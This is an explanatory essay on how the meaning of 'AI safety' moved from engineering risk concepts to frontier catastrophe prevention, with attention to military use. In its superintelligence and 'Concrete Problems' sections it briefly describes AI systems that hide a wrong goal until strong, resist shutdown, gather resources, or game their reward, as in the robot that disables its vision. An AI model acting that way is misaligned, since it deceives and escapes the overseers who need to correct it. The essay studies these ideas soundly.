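# How "AI safety" moved from engineering safety to preventing catastrophe, and what that means for military use

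## What does "safety" mean in engineering?

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. The term combines two traditions that developed separately. Safety engineers, who work on aircraft, reactors and railway signals, ask whether a particular system in a particular use exposes people to unacceptable risk. At frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, "safety" has come to mean mainly preventing catastrophe, especially from CBRN uplift and loss of control. CBRN uplift is help from a model that makes it easier to build or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Loss of control means an AI system acting outside human direction in a way that people cannot readily correct.

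The difference matters most when militaries buy these models, because militaries have their own long-standing engineering rules about what counts as safe. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) argue that AI developers have changed what engineers' safety terms mean. Judging that claim requires knowing what the terms originally meant.

### Harm, hazard and risk

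Many engineering definitions of safety go back to Guide 51, which two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, wrote for the committees that draft standards. The first edition defined safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm". The current edition is ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), and Khlaaf and West quote a later wording of the guide, "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Under either wording, a ladder is safe if people accept its remaining risk, even though somebody may still fall off it. Habli's *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (2024) applies almost the same definition to AI: "Freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI".

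Harm in this tradition is mostly physical. Habli, a safety engineer at the University of York, says the field has focused first on human health, then on property, and more recently on psychological well-being and the environment. Debates about AI also count discrimination, misinformation and threats to democratic institutions as harms. Habli would include these, but he also wants AI safety to build on the specialist methods that engineers developed for the narrower set of harms.

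OPSS, the British government's product-safety office, defines a hazard as "a potential source of harm". Engineers usually mean a state of the system that can lead to harm. Habli gives the example of a driverless car that misreads a "slow down" sign in fog. The car has not hit anything yet, but it is going too fast for the road ahead.

Electropedia's *risk* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online dictionary, follows Guide 51 in defining risk as a combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. Habli gives the common technical version, which multiplies the two. By that measure, a one-in-a-hundred chance of an accident that kills a hundred people is equal to one certain death, though few people regard those as equivalent. Khlaaf and West explain that specialists therefore distinguish individual risk, the yearly probability that a given person dies, from societal risk, the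 probability of an event with many deaths.

Electropedia's 2013 entry defines *tolerable risk* as risk accepted "in a given context based on the current values of society". A risk threshold puts this into practice by setting a level above which somebody must act and below which people may accept the risk. Khlaaf and West cite Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of probabilistic risk analysis, who recommended an upper bound for nuclear power of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, roughly the level of risk that people accept in ordinary life.

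Engineers can estimate a risk, but that does not entitle them to decide how much risk is acceptable. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) calls this kind of question "trans-scientific", a term from Alvin Weinberg, a former head of Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Scientists can inform the answer, but it also depends on moral and political judgement. Habli concludes that the people exposed to a risk, or representatives they trust, should help decide whether it is acceptable.

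### Safety belongs to a system in a use

The car that can't see in fog would endanger almost nobody on an empty test track, even with the same software and error rate. This is why Habli treats safety as a property of the whole system, and one that changes with context. By context he means the other software and hardware around the AI, the physical surroundings, the people who use it and the social setting, such as a hospital that relies on a diagnostic tool because it is short of staff. This approach is hard to apply to general-purpose models. Habli writes that their developers often avoid specifying a purpose, and that customers who have one in mind often lack the access to the model and its data that they need to estimate risk properly.

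An accident can also happen when every component works as specified. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2012) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose landing legs produced spurious signals when they deployed during descent. Engineers expected this noise, and it was not a fault in the legs. The programmers had learned that such signals meant touchdown, so the onboard software responded to them by shutting down the descent engines, and the lander crashed. The legs and the software both met their requirements, but the designers had missed how the two would interact. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident, and more reliable legs or code would not have prevented it.

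### Reliability is a different property

Leveson defines reliability as the probability that something satisfies its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. Whether something has failed therefore depends on its specification. If a driver brakes too late to avoid the car in front, the brakes have not failed, because nobody designed them to stop a car in that distance. Safety is the absence of accidents, and an accident is an unplanned and unacceptable loss, whether or not any part failed.

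Reliability and safety are separate properties in whole systems as well as in parts. A chemical plant may run for years without interruption while leaking toxins into the neighbourhood, which makes it reliable but unsafe. A plant that shuts down harmlessly at every small fault is safe, though too unreliable to produce much. The distinction also applies to people. Operators who ignore a procedure are unreliable by definition, yet Leveson notes many cases in which they prevented an accident by doing so. At Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant, operators contributed to the 1979 accident by following their instructions.

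Designers sometimes have to trade safety against the mission. Leveson distinguishes requirements, which come from the mission, from constraints, which limit how an organisation may carry it out. Her starkest example is a nuclear bomb. Short of not building the bomb, the most effective protections against accidental detonation also make it less likely to detonate when intended. War makes such conflicts worse. Dulac and colleagues point out that an aircraft carrier on peacetime exercises can cancel flying in bad weather with little consequence, but in combat, recovering aircraft safely competes with operating quickly.

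Leveson concludes that, for systems in general, high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". Reliability still matters to the safety of a particular system wherever a part's failure creates a hazard. A spelling checker that errs once in fifty words endangers nobody, but software that proposes targets and errs at the same rate may well endanger people, depending on what the people and equipment around it do with the proposals.

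### Safety and security

Engineers also separate accidents from attacks by intent. Habli counts unintended harm as a safety incident and malicious harm as a security event. Intent alone does not make harm a security event, since a surgeon cuts on purpose and with good reason. By this standard, CBRN uplift looks like a security problem because a person intends the killing, while loss of control looks more like an accident.

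Safety is harder to define for weapons, since their purpose is to do harm. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the standard known as MIL-STD-882E, uses the word "mishap" for events that cause *unintentional* death, injury, damage to equipment or property, or damage to the environment. A missile that explodes in storage is therefore a mishap, but one that destroys its intended target is not. An intermediate case is a weapon that works as designed but hits the wrong people. In 1994, friendly fire brought down US Army helicopters over the Iraqi no-fly zone. Leveson analyses this as an accident because her definition requires an unplanned and unacceptable loss, but not a malfunction.

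### Integrity levels: a worked example

Where a device exists purely to prevent harm, its reliability becomes a direct measure of safety, and engineers can put a number on what they need from it. IEC 61508, the IEC's general standard for safety functions built from electrical, electronic and programmable parts, does this with four safety integrity levels (SILs). Khlaaf and West set out the bands for a function that has to act on demand:

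| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 |

Suppose that pressure in a chemical reactor runs too high once every two years, or 0.5 times a year, and that an automatic shutdown valve is the only thing that then prevents an explosion. Suppose too that the tolerable rate of explosions is one in 10,000 years. An explosion needs both a demand on the valve and a failure of the valve, so the highest tolerable probability of failure is

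$$\frac{\text{tolerable rate of explosions}}{\text{rate of demands}} = \frac{0.0001 \text{ per year}}{0.5 \text{ per year}} = 0.0002$$

The valve must cut the rate of explosions from 0.5 a year to 0.0001 a year, so it may fail on at most 2 in 10,000 demands. This is a risk reduction factor of 5,000, which falls within SIL 3.

The required integrity level depends on the plant as much as on the valve. In a process where pressure runs high only once in twenty years, the same tolerable rate allows 2 failures in 1,000 demands. This is a risk reduction of 500, so SIL 2 is enough. The level can't be set until someone specifies where the valve will go and what happens if it sticks.

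Failure probabilities this low are also hard to demonstrate. Using tests alone, engineers would need about 15,000 independent trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the valve fails on no more than 2 demands in 10,000. In practice they also use design analysis, data about the parts and control of the development process. This method is even harder to apply to software. Leveson observes that engineers usually treat component failures as random, whereas the design errors behind interaction accidents are not. A flaw in the logic will produce the same wrong action every time the triggering conditions recur, and a failure rate measured under other conditions is little help in predicting it.

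### The US military's risk matrix

American defence programmes use a coarser tool, MIL-STD-882E, which covers every kind of hazard. The standard dates from May 2012. Its latest amendment, Change 1, came in September 2023, according to *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a reference page on defence purchasing by AcqNotes. Slides published by NDIA, the US defence industry's association, show that officials were planning in 2024 for a possible successor, 882F. The Department of the Air Force (2026) still used 882E with Change 1 in a May 2026 safety instruction for its Arnold test complex.

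The Department of Defense defines safety as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, occupational illness, damage to equipment or property, or damage to the environment. For each hazard, a programme first asks how bad the resulting mishap could be. The 2012 text sets four severity categories:

- **Catastrophic:** death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant damage to the environment, or a loss of at least $10 million.
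- **Critical:** permanent partial disability, injury or illness that may put at least three people in hospital, reversible significant damage to the environment, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million.
- **Marginal:** an injury or illness that costs at least one working day, reversible moderate damage to the environment, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million.
- **Negligible:** anything less.

A single death is enough to put a mishap in the top category. The programme then judges how likely the mishap is and looks up the risk level in a matrix. The numerical bands below come from an appendix that the Department offers as guidance only. A programme without good data may use verbal descriptions instead, such as "likely to occur sometime in the life of an item" for Occasional.

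| Probability of the mishap | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (less than 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

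If a fault could kill a crew member and engineers rate it as Occasional, the risk is High. A redesign that makes the death Remote lowers the risk to Serious, and one that makes it Improbable lowers it to Medium. The risk never reaches Low, however rare the death becomes. A sixth level, Eliminated, applies only when the hazard no longer exists, and the Department does not let a programme claim it through training, warnings or protective equipment. Engineers choosing a remedy should likewise try first to design the hazard out, then to reduce it by altering the design, then to add protective devices, then alarms, and use signs, procedures and training last.

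The Department of the Air Force reminds its engineers that a probability in such a matrix means nothing without a period of exposure, because one in a thousand per flight is a very different risk from one in a thousand over the life of an aircraft. Its instruction also applies Leveson's distinction by telling them to analyse the risk of the hazard, "not the failure", and it limits the credit they may give to human intervention. According to the figures it cites, people err between one time in a thousand and one time in ten in safety-critical tasks. A programme that relies on a person as a main safeguard may therefore rate the mishap's probability no lower than level C, which is Occasional in the parent standard.

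882E treats software separately. Engineers first assess how severe the harm from a software function could be and how much control the function has over the outcome, without considering likelihood. These two factors determine how much analysis and testing the function needs. The Department's definition of software includes commercial off-the-shelf products, and its guidance is to count missing evidence as risk, so a product should be considered riskier if its supplier doesn't disclose how it works.

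In 882E, "acceptable risk" is risk that the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further mitigation. Before the authority accepts a Serious or High risk, a representative of the users must formally agree. This is narrower than Guide 51's appeal to "the current values of society", but it makes a named official answerable for the decision. The Department also defines system safety as the pursuit of acceptable risk within the constraints of operational effectiveness, time and cost, so in this standard the mission limits safety from the outset.

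### Safety cases, and test and evaluation

A safety case is the document in which engineers argue that this work has succeeded. Khlaaf and West describe the traditional form as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined operating environment, and regulators often base approval on it. For the reactor valve, the main claim would be that explosions will happen no more than once in 10,000 years at this plant. Supporting claims would cover how often pressure runs high and how often the valve sticks, each with its own evidence, such as operating records, fault analyses and test results. The threshold is set first, and the case has to show that the plant meets it. Habli values the format because it exposes assumptions to challenge. If the plant's owners later change the process so that pressure runs high every month, a reader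 can see which part of the argument no longer holds.

Test and evaluation is how armed forces check that a system meets its specification and works in the conditions of its use. Khlaaf and West make the usual distinction between its two parts. Verification checks whether the system meets its specifications, including safety requirements. Validation checks whether it fulfils its purpose in its operational environment without causing unacceptable risk. The Mars Polar Lander's software would have passed verification, since it did what its requirements specified. Only a test of the legs, software and engines together, in conditions like those of a real descent, could have caught the error.

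## How did "AI safety" come to mean preventing catastrophe?

Verification needs a specification to check a system against, and machine learning often provides none. A program that detects tumours, for example, works out its own rule from thousands of labelled scans, and its designers may be unable to state that rule. "AI safety" became the name for two projects. During the 2010s engineers tried to extend the methods they used for boilers and trains to such software, while a small circle of writers on superintelligence, meaning machines far more capable than any person, feared that such machines could end human history.

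### From safety engineering

In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016), IBM researcher Varshney adopted the engineers' definition almost unchanged, defining safety as "the reduction or minimization of risk and uncertainty of harmful events". An event counted as harmful only if its human cost was high enough. Risk was the expected cost of harm when people know the probabilities. Epistemic uncertainty meant that people don't know the probabilities but could in principle find them out.

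Standard training methods deal with risk and ignore this uncertainty. They look for the model $h$ with the lowest average error on $m$ training examples:

$$R_m^{emp}(h) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L(h(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an input such as a scan, $y_i$ is the correct answer, and $L$ is a penalty for the gap between that answer and the model's prediction. Suppose 100 scans out of 10,000 show a rare cancer, and a model misses all 100 but reads the rest correctly. Its average error is only 1%, but a hundred patients go untreated. Varshney objected that $L$ usually measures an abstract distance rather than lives or health. He added that the average is a poor guide when patients differ from those in the training data, or when a clinic will use the model on only a handful of people.

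He put medical diagnosis, loan approval and prison sentencing in a class he called Type A, where safety is paramount. Choosing the top story for a news site was Type B, where average performance is good enough. For Type A he adapted four strategies from engineering:

- Designers can remove a hazard from the start, as airship builders did when they gave up hydrogen. The equivalent is to use models that people can interpret and to drop inputs with no causal link to the outcome.
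- They can keep a safety margin. If $\theta$ stands for whatever the designers don't know, such as which patients will turn up, they can choose $h$ to minimise the worst case of $R(h,\theta)/R^*(\theta)$, where $R^*(\theta)$ is the lowest risk anyone could have achieved by knowing $\theta$.
- They can let the model decline to answer and pass the case to a person.
- They can add procedures around the model, such as audits and warnings for operators who aren't specialists.

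In discussing the third strategy, Varshney warned that a model can give a high confidence score for no good reason. Scores tend to be low when a case lies near the boundary between two categories, but a patient with a rare combination of features may lie far from that boundary, in a region where the model had no training examples. He recommended that a person examine every case in such a region. A follow-up, *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016), kept the same definition and extended it to cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical machinery such as a car.

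### From superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, reasoned about machines that had not been built. In 2000 he co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and he called its goal "Friendly AI". In a 2008 book chapter on AI and global risk, he distinguished technical failure, in which builders misunderstand how their code will behave, from philosophical failure, in which they succeed in building the wrong thing. He argued that a powerful AI could kill people without hating them, because "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

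Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, had already defined this kind of danger in 2002. He called it an existential risk, one that could "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His book *Superintelligence* (2014) set out the full argument. A highly intelligent system could, in principle, have almost any goal, and gaining resources and avoiding being switched off would usually help it achieve that goal. A system with a slightly wrong goal might therefore behave well while it is weak and turn on people once it is strong enough to win. Bostrom called the task of preventing this "the control problem".

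If he is right, engineers lose one of their main tools, learning from accidents. Aviation became safe largely because investigators learned from crashes, but an accident that killed everyone would leave nobody to learn from it. Researchers would have to get the design right in advance, by reasoning about systems they could not yet test. Sceptics found this too speculative to guide research.

### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

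*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) offered something that both sides could work on. Its six authors came from Google Brain, Stanford, Berkeley and OpenAI, and two of them, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, later co-founded the AI developer Anthropic. They treated "AI safety" as the public's name for reducing the risk of accidents, which they defined as "unintended and harmful behavior" resulting from the poor design of an AI system. In a typical accident, a system built for a particular task produces harmful results that its designer did not expect.

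Under the 2016 definition, whether a harm is an accident depends on what the designer intended, whereas Leveson asks whether the loss was unplanned and unacceptable. A harm that the designer foresaw and tolerated is therefore not an accident under the 2016 definition, even if the victims never agreed to it. Deliberate attacks are not accidents either. Amodei and colleagues listed "abuse", the use of machine learning to attack or harm people, as a related but separate problem, along with privacy, fairness and security. CBRN uplift would therefore have fallen outside their subject in 2016.

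They illustrated five research problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

| Problem | What the robot might do | Where the design goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way | The objective omits things that people care about |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its own vision so that it sees no mess | The objective has a loophole |
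| Scalable oversight | Throw away a stray phone as if it were a sweet wrapper | People can judge the robot's choices, but not often enough |
| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical outlet while trying out techniques | Learning requires experiments, and some are dangerous |
| Distributional shift | Apply office habits on a factory floor | The place of use differs from the place of training |

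Most of the remedies they considered had problems of their own. To protect the vase, a designer could penalise the robot for any change to the room, but the robot would then try to stop anyone else from changing it. The designer could compare the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing is a poor baseline for a robot that is already carrying a heavy box. Penalising influence in general is also hard to formalise. By one mathematical measure, a button that cuts the power to a million houses gives an agent only one bit of influence, because the agent can only press it or leave it alone.

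Amodei and colleagues distanced their work from writing about superintelligence, arguing that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", though they acknowledged that MIRI had studied some of the same problems "at a more philosophical level". They praised the engineers who had formally verified the American aircraft collision avoidance system, proving mathematically that it behaves as required, but noted that such proofs are often infeasible for modern machine learning. They expected practical work on their five problems to help with both short-term and long-term risks, so people worried about factory robots and people worried about extinction could run the same experiments.

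The paper gives less attention to software that advises people. Amodei and colleagues thought systems that "simply output a recommendation to human users", such as speech systems, usually have limited potential to cause harm. But Varshney was most concerned about diagnosis and sentencing, where a person decides with advice from a model. Decision support systems, which give people information or recommendations to act on, can belong in his Type A, and a system that proposes military targets clearly does.

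### What the cleaning robot left out

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), a short workshop paper whose latest references date from 2020, Raji and Dobbe argued that real accidents did not fit the five problems very well. They examined cases that seemed to match each of three problems.

The problem of safe exploration seemed to describe the crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a woman. The software had failed to identify a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, and the operator was looking at a phone. But Uber was testing the car because it expected mistakes, and managers could check for inattentive operators by reviewing their behaviour after each trip. Federal investigators found that managers "rarely did so" and criticised Uber's "inadequate safety culture". In Florida in 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck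 that its software had not distinguished from the sky. The driver could have taken over at any moment, but he had come to rely on the system and did not understand its limits. In both crashes a person could have intervened, and the failure was in how people used that safeguard.

IBM's Watson was meant to advise cancer doctors at the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, which spent $62 million on it over five years. Raji and Dobbe treat it as a case of scalable oversight, because privacy law prevented IBM from using patient records and it relied on guidelines and journal articles instead. Watson's advice was often too general to help, and the system adapted badly to new evidence. Doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines after a drug was approved on results from 55 patients, but only four of those patients had lung cancer, too few to change Watson's predictions.

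As an example of side effects, they chose a lawsuit over private viewing records that Netflix had exposed in a contest to improve its recommendations. They questioned the word "unintended", since a company may know that its product harms people and go ahead because it is profitable. They also counted harms that occur before anyone uses a model, such as poor pay for the workers who label its training data.

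The criticism identifies a real gap, even though a few chosen cases can't show how common such failures are, and Amodei and colleagues had offered a research agenda for machine learning, not a complete theory of accidents. Someone who checked Uber's programme against the five problems might have improved the pedestrian detector and never asked whether managers watched the recordings. Safety engineers would have asked, because they treat the organisation as part of the system.

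### Two senses in circulation

By 2020 the term had at least two uses. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) defines AI safety as work that "seeks technical solutions" to problems that make an AI's behaviour diverge from its designer's intentions. The definition follows Amodei and colleagues, and the paper divides the field into specification, robustness and assurance. Assurance covers understanding a system and keeping control of it, including the ability to turn it off.

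A year later, *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) described AI safety as a field that "focuses on long-term risks associated with the creation of AGI", or artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that equals people at almost all mental tasks. It explained the field using the five problems that Amodei and colleagues posed in 2016, including the vase example, although they had chosen those problems partly to avoid depending on distant scenarios.

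AI safety was also coming to include security. A 2022 survey by Hendrycks and colleagues, which *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) cites alongside *Concrete Problems*, named four unsolved problems: robustness, monitoring, alignment (making a system act as people intend) and systemic safety, which included defending against cyberattacks that AI makes worse. So before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people already used "AI safety" to mean preventing catastrophe, and the idea that it covers malicious users was also in use. Governments and the largest developers adopted both ideas in 2023.

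### 2023

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit that Dan Hendrycks directs, published a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and comparing that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field. The statement mentioned no other harm from AI, and the word "safety" appeared only in the organisation's name.

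In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) gave lawmakers a more detailed description of what to regulate. It defined frontier AI as highly capable foundation models that could have "dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". Foundation models are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The paper's examples of dangerous capabilities were helping a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, spreading disinformation tailored to each reader, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks and evading human control.

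They explicitly left aside risks from existing systems, which they wrote "should be urgently addressed", but by other policies. They also excluded narrow models, even plainly dangerous ones. One of their own examples of emerging chemical risk was a drug-discovery system that proposed more than 40,000 toxic molecules when researchers set it to look for poisons. They would have left that system to more targeted rules because it did only one kind of task. They gave reliability a minor place, hoping that assessing models before release would make them less likely to "behave unpredictably and unreliably".

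Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September. It introduced AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and promised stricter safeguards as models became more dangerous. A model would reach the third level if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or textbook, or if it showed early signs of acting autonomously. Anthropic also committed to pausing if its safeguards fell behind. The levels were based on a model's capacity to contribute to catastrophe, not its error rate, so frequent bad medical advice would not have moved a model up a level.

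Delegates from 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the purpose was "to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI". Out-Law News, a law firm's news service, reported that the government defined frontier AI by generality and capability, as models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day. The definition does not refer to how the models are used.

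The government's discussion paper for the summit covered more than the agenda did, including bias and labour market disruption as well as misuse and loss of control. The delegates' statement, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), also opens broadly, with a call for AI that is "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible". It then narrows its focus, giving developers of frontier AI "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety and asking them to be open about their plans, in particular "to prevent misuse and issues of control". CFG, a European think tank, notes that the countries singled out biotechnology and cybersecurity. They also recognised human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy, but as broader effects of AI.

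In a second statement from Bletchley, the UK government (2023) recorded that ten countries, the European Union and ten companies saw the importance of working together to test new models for "critical national security, safety and societal risks". That phrase still lists safety separately from national security.

### The usage in 2026

The summit also led to a regular scientific assessment, the International AI Safety Report. The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), *International AI Safety Report 2026*, keeps reliability as a subject of its own. It divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks:

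| Category | Risks covered |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | AI-generated content and criminal activity; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks |
| Malfunctions | Reliability challenges; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour market impacts; risks to human autonomy |

Reliability is therefore in the same category as loss of control. Bengio and colleagues define it as the extent to which a system "functions as intended by the developer or user". This is looser than Leveson's definition, but the concern is recognisably the same. They cite fabricated legal precedents, faulty code and a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. They worry more about AI agents, which act with little supervision, because people have less chance to catch a mistake before it does damage. They conclude that no combination of current methods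 provides the high reliability that critical domains require.

They also treat reliability as more than an early form of loss of control. Based on evidence published before December 2025, they judged that errors by AI systems had already harmed people, but that the systems still lacked the capabilities for loss of control.

In other respects the scope shrank. The second edition drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the first covered in January 2025, to concentrate on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio and colleagues say they want to complement other assessments, including a new United Nations scientific panel, so the omission doesn't mean that they consider those harms unimportant. None of the eight risk sections is devoted to military use.

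People from both traditions now contribute to the same report. John McDermid, a safety engineer at York, is one of its senior advisers, and its informal reviewers include Varshney, Dobbe, Hendrycks and Anderljung. Dobbe had criticized the first edition in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025).

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also uses engineering vocabulary. Its research agenda has headings for system safety assessment, validation and verification, as well as one for loss of control. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) combines experts' warnings about biological misuse with records of actual incidents, which involve harm to people's rights, physical safety and property. However, the British and American AI Safety Institutes both dropped "Safety" from their names in 2025, and the British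 institute replaced it with "Security".

### Why did catastrophe come first?

Anderljung and colleagues make the best case that the technology itself changed what AI safety had to address. Most AI rules had applied to particular settings, such as policing or critical infrastructure. But a general-purpose model can be used in many settings, since its developer may offer it to anyone through a chatbot. New abilities can appear unexpectedly in training or emerge after release, and users keep finding ways around the safeguards. Copies can also spread, as they did when Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023 and people posted it on public websites within a week. If nobody can predict a model's uses or recall it, it makes sense to look for dangerous abilities before release.

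That explains why attention moved from uses to models, but it does less to explain why weapons and loss of control came ahead of ordinary mistakes. A model that invents legal precedents may do so in every law office that uses it, so wide use is just as good a reason to worry about reliability. Severity is part of the reason, because a pandemic could kill millions of people and a false citation usually can't. But putting the most severe harms first is a judgement about priorities that people had made years before these models existed.

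Some of those people funded the field. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, launched a research programme in 2015 with $10 million from Elon Musk, and one of its grants supported Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*. Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the effective altruism movement, later gave $30 million to OpenAI and funded the Center for AI Safety. Effective altruists look for the most effective ways to do good, and many of them rank extinction among the most important problems. This support helped to create a profession, with jobs and conferences for people who shared the concern. But it also supported work on *Concrete Problems*, which used a cleaning robot as its example, so funding explains the field's growth better than its narrowing to catastrophe.

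Companies also had reasons to define safety as preventing catastrophe. Khlaaf and West argue that developers gain when they can set the terms by which others judge their products. A company can test its own model for knowledge of pathogens, whereas testing its reliability in a hospital requires facts about the hospital. Warnings that a model could be enormously dangerous also advertise how powerful it is. Three of the six lead authors on *Frontier AI Regulation* worked for OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so developers' staff helped to write the new definition. However, the paper doesn't read like a simple defence of company interests. It said self-regulation was unlikely to be enough and discussed licences and penalties for developers. Critics answered that large companies can afford licences that newcomers often can't. The lead authors' affiliations show that companies had influence, but they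 don't establish the companies' motives.

Governments took up the subject later and made the new emphasis official. Britain announced its summit in June 2023, about a week after the one-sentence statement on extinction. Ministers were looking for a problem that crossed borders and that no regulator already handled. Medical devices, cars and aircraft had their own safety authorities, which could in principle deal with unreliable AI in their fields. But no authority was responsible for checking whether a chatbot could help someone make a weapon, and within months Britain and the United States had each set up an institute to do it.

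## Has the meaning shifted, widened or split?

People who say that "AI safety" has changed its meaning may be describing any of three changes. The meaning may have shifted from tolerable risk in a given use to the prevention of catastrophe. It may have widened to include extinction and unfair loans as well as crashes and toxic leaks. Or it may have split, with engineers keeping their meaning while a separate community used the same word for something else. Khlaaf and West describe a shift when they accuse developers of "safety revisionism", by which they mean replacing established safety terms and methods with looser ones.

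Researchers have continued to work on ordinary failures, so "shifted" describes research poorly. "Widened" describes official definitions fairly well, since governments and institutes have added one kind of harm after another. A split best explains how the engineers' meaning and the catastrophe meaning can both be in daily use, though researchers have measured a different split more carefully than this one.

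### What researchers worked on

If the catastrophic meaning had replaced the older one, research on ordinary failures should have dwindled. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) looked for such research in two large databases of mostly peer-reviewed work. They searched titles, abstracts and keywords for a term such as "machine learning" together with a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". Limiting the results to papers about designing, training, running or retiring AI systems left 2,666. Following links from 11 influential papers to related work added 117. They kept 383 after removing papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive or applied only to one narrow domain.

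They sorted these by inductive coding, developing the categories as they read instead of fixing them all beforehand. They added to each paper's own keywords, merged similar ones, and ended with eight types of risk.

| Type of risk | Papers | Share of labels | Typical concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | 110 | 23.2% | Errors on corrupted or mislabelled data |
| Lack of monitoring | 72 | 15.2% | Models whose workings nobody can inspect |
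| System misspecification | 66 | 13.9% | Wrong or outdated requirements |
| Lack of control enforcement | 57 | 12.0% | Goals that conflict with what people want |
| Unsafe exploration | 54 | 11.4% | Dangerous trial and error |
| Adversarial attack | 49 | 10.3% | Inputs designed to fool the model |
| Non-stationary distribution | 47 | 9.9% | Conditions that change after training |
| Undesirable behaviour | 20 | 4.2% | Systems that resist correction or modify themselves |

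The counts add up to 475 because some papers address more than one risk. Robustness, meaning the ability to cope with noise, attacks and changed conditions, accounts for 206 labels, or 43%. Without deliberate attacks, the figure is 33%. Papers that discuss extinction directly are in the smallest category. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025), an article about the review, says that only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction, while about two-thirds proposed or tested concrete remedies. Concern about losing control was somewhat more common than concern about extinction, since the 57 papers on control include work on AI whose goals conflict with human preferences. Even so, these researchers were clearly still studying ordinary failures.

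The review is weaker evidence about what researchers *called* their work. Because "robust" was one of the search terms, a paper on classifying data with noisy labels could qualify even if the phrase "AI safety" never appeared in it. The choice of search terms therefore partly explains the high count for robustness. The rule against narrow applications has the opposite effect, because it would exclude work that engineers consider central, such as a study of one hospital's diagnostic tool.

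Robustness is also not quite the same as reliability. A model that copes well with artificially blurred scans has passed a useful test, but that test doesn't measure how often the model will fail in a given clinic over a year. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh classed only 7 of the 383 papers, or 1.8%, as real-world testing. Far more offered algorithms or simulations.

A count of papers is even weaker evidence of how companies and the public use the word. The search ended on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened, so it doesn't cover what happened after governments took up the term. It also left out most preprints and company research, and the online forums where many people discuss catastrophic risk. The count also gives every paper the same weight, although a minister's speech or a developer's policy reaches far more people than a paper on noisy labels.

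Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh start from the observation that recent debate has narrowed to existential risk, and Kasirzadeh blames congressional hearings, newspaper columns and technology entrepreneurs for much of the narrowing. Researchers may have kept studying a wide range of failures while the people who spoke for "AI safety" in public talked mainly about existential risk.

### Concept creep

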